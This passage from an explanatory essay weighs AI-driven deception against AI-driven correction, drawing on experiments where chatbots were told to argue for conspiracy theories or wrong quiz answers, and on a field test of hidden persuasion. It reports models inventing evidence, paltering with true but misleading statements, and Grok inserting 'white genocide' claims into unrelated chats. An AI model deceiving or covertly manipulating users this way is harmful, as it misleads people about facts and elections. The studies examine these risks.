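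It also leaves out deterrence. Chuai and colleagues found no detectable fall in misleading posts by accounts that had received a note. But fear of a first note may keep some people from posting falsehoods, and a comparison of accounts that had already posted something misleading can't detect that.

Chatbot checks could add more, because Grok answers questions about many posts that never get a note. Nobody has measured how much a reply from Grok reduces reposting of the original post, so there is no estimate for the model. Most replies get few views, but one that persuades somebody with a large following not to repost could greatly reduce the post's spread.

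The biggest omission may be repeated falsehoods. In Eastmere, the post with the note had 400,000 views and its 39 copies had another 200,000. Attaching the same note to every copy would raise coverage by half, from 1.2% to 1.8% in the example. Someone who reads one note may also recognise the next copy as false without a note.

### What each side can do that the other can't

A deceiver needs no evidence or approval. Someone who falsely claims that Eastmere's polling places are closed can blame a flood at nine o'clock, a gas leak at ten and a staff shortage at eleven. The stories don't have to be consistent, since different people may believe different ones. A note writer needs a source and at least ten ratings, some from people who usually disagree, and loses trust by being wrong.

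But one fact refutes all three stories. If the election office's page lists every polling place as open, the reason someone gives for the closure doesn't matter. The correction can stay the same while the rumour changes, and it gets easier to support as more evidence appears. X can also place it directly under the false post, an advantage deceivers don't have unless they control the platform.

Some falsehoods are also hard to defend. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told chatbots to argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. The chatbots gave up in 8% of conversations when the assigned answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Almost half of the conversations in which they gave up were about a question involving a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day.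 The starter reaches half its ten-day size on day nine, so a chatbot told to argue for day five can't make the arithmetic work.

Better models may not have this handicap. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations in the last experiment, although Jones and colleagues had removed some of the hardest questions by then. The handicap may also matter less for ordinary rumours, such as a claim that a school hall has flooded, because they contain no arithmetic and are logically possible.

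### The same model on both sides

Researchers can compare truth and falsehood fairly by having one model argue for both. Costello and colleagues did this with conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In all but one of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

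| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change when debunking it | False claims when promoting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
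| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

Even with OpenAI's usual safeguards, the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. On average, both it and the version without safeguards raised belief when promoting about as much as they lowered it when debunking. In the first experiment, however, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often persuaded people that there might be something to a theory, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon theirs.

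Participants in that experiment also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments slightly higher than the debunking chatbot's, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.8. But ratings of the chatbots pooled across all four experiments favoured debunking, so there is no clear sign that people generally prefer a chatbot that misleads them.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by almost two-thirds and hardly changed the effect of debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o didn't argue for it. It often set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect.

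It did this mainly with true statements that gave a false impression, which the researchers call *paltering*. For example, a chatbot can mention a real government secret and let the listener infer a larger plot. Fact-checkers would struggle to correct such a conversation even if they could see it, because each sentence might be accurate.

GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and argued against the theory in most of the rest. The other three models in the last experiment usually complied. Newer versions may behave differently, but the result shows that a capable model can refuse to promote conspiracy theories and still talk people out of them.

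### Does truth persuade better?

A quiz makes it easier to compare correction with deception because each question has a correct answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some people answered alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

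People followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Most of that gap comes from counting people who would have answered correctly anyway as following a truthful chatbot, rather than from persuasion. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Truthful arguments from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1.

AI corrected a larger share of the people who could be corrected than it misled of those who could be misled. If 30% would have been wrong on their own, a gain of 12 points corrects about two-fifths of them, while a loss of 15 points misleads only about a fifth of the 70% who would have been right. The difference is probably because some people knew the answer and resisted the deception. Deception still had the larger total effect because more people started out right.

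Jones and colleagues also found that when a chatbot disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. The estimated advantage of being right was only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their answer, and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confidence mostly protected people who were already right. Few people know enough about a new rumour to have that protection.

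Truth may also have less of an advantage when AI does the persuading than when people do. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the gaps differed. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders was also larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points).

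People can learn to distrust a misleading chatbot if they find out it was wrong. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot argued for a wrong answer in the last of five conversations. Some participants had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation. The chatbot misled 67% of them if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among participants who never saw the correct answers, it misled 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, so they had not learned whether to trust it. A visible note gives readers some of this feedback about an account, but private conversations with a chatbot usually provide none.

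A warning might help when feedback is missing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy questions, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive on them. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its estimated effect by at least two points on every question, while a simpler label did little. However, a deceiver has no reason to disclose that intent.

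*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that can be given without the deceiver's cooperation. The warning told people that chatbots can sound confident and still be wrong, and that someone may have instructed a chatbot to manipulate them. People who heed such a warning may also discount a chatbot's honest corrections.

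### Optimists, pessimists and doubters

Optimists point out that people change their minds when they see good evidence. Thomas Costello calls the debunking results "cause for optimism" in Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. In the later experiment on the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello and colleagues found that conversations could reduce conspiracy beliefs within days of an event.

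The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories offer another argument for optimism. In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as large an effect as promotion on what participants were willing to post. If people are embarrassed to share a doubtful claim, correction could influence what they share more than deception does, even when the two are equally effective at changing what they believe.

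However, embarrassment doesn't restrain automated accounts, and a swarm of them could post whatever its owner wanted. Deceivers can also choose a model that complies, or remove the safeguards from one that refuses. Most people who see a false post on X never see a note on it. Optimists have good evidence that corrections work on the people who see them, but much less evidence that enough people will see them.

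Pessimists expect AI to become too persuasive for people to resist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), leading models were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional persuaders who had strong incentives to win. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025) describes a scenario from the non-profit Center for Humane Technology in which a system called Alpha-persuade joins social media discussions and learns from each reaction. The name alludes to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go better than any human. Such a system could change its message in seconds, while a correction waits hours for raters.

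But persuasion is harder to practise than Go. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, and every game had a clear winner. A persuader needs real people, who respond slowly and may not reveal what they believe. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, persuasion rose by two or three points at best. This is less of a limit for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, since it can observe far more reactions. Correctors could train on the same kind of data, though people would still have to be willing to listen to them.

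Others doubt that either side can move mass opinion much. Their best evidence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers built a chatbot service that registered voters from three American states used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some people with an ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

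| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. That explains only part of the weak result, because even if those people didn't change their views at all, the others would have moved by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than an argument does.

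The doubters have the better evidence on slow changes in political attitudes. But a false claim about polling places can keep some people at home for a few hours without changing their politics. A one-point shift could also decide a close vote, and the experiment doesn't rule one out, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

The experiment also suggests that a chatbot would achieve little by slipping corrections into unrelated conversations. Correctors have one advantage, because the most effective kind of conversation happens more naturally in fact-checking. Many people already ask chatbots whether a post is true, but few ask to be talked into a policy.

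The same habit gives whoever controls the chatbot a chance to mislead users. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice because they were unrelated to users' questions. A slanted answer to someone who had asked about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.
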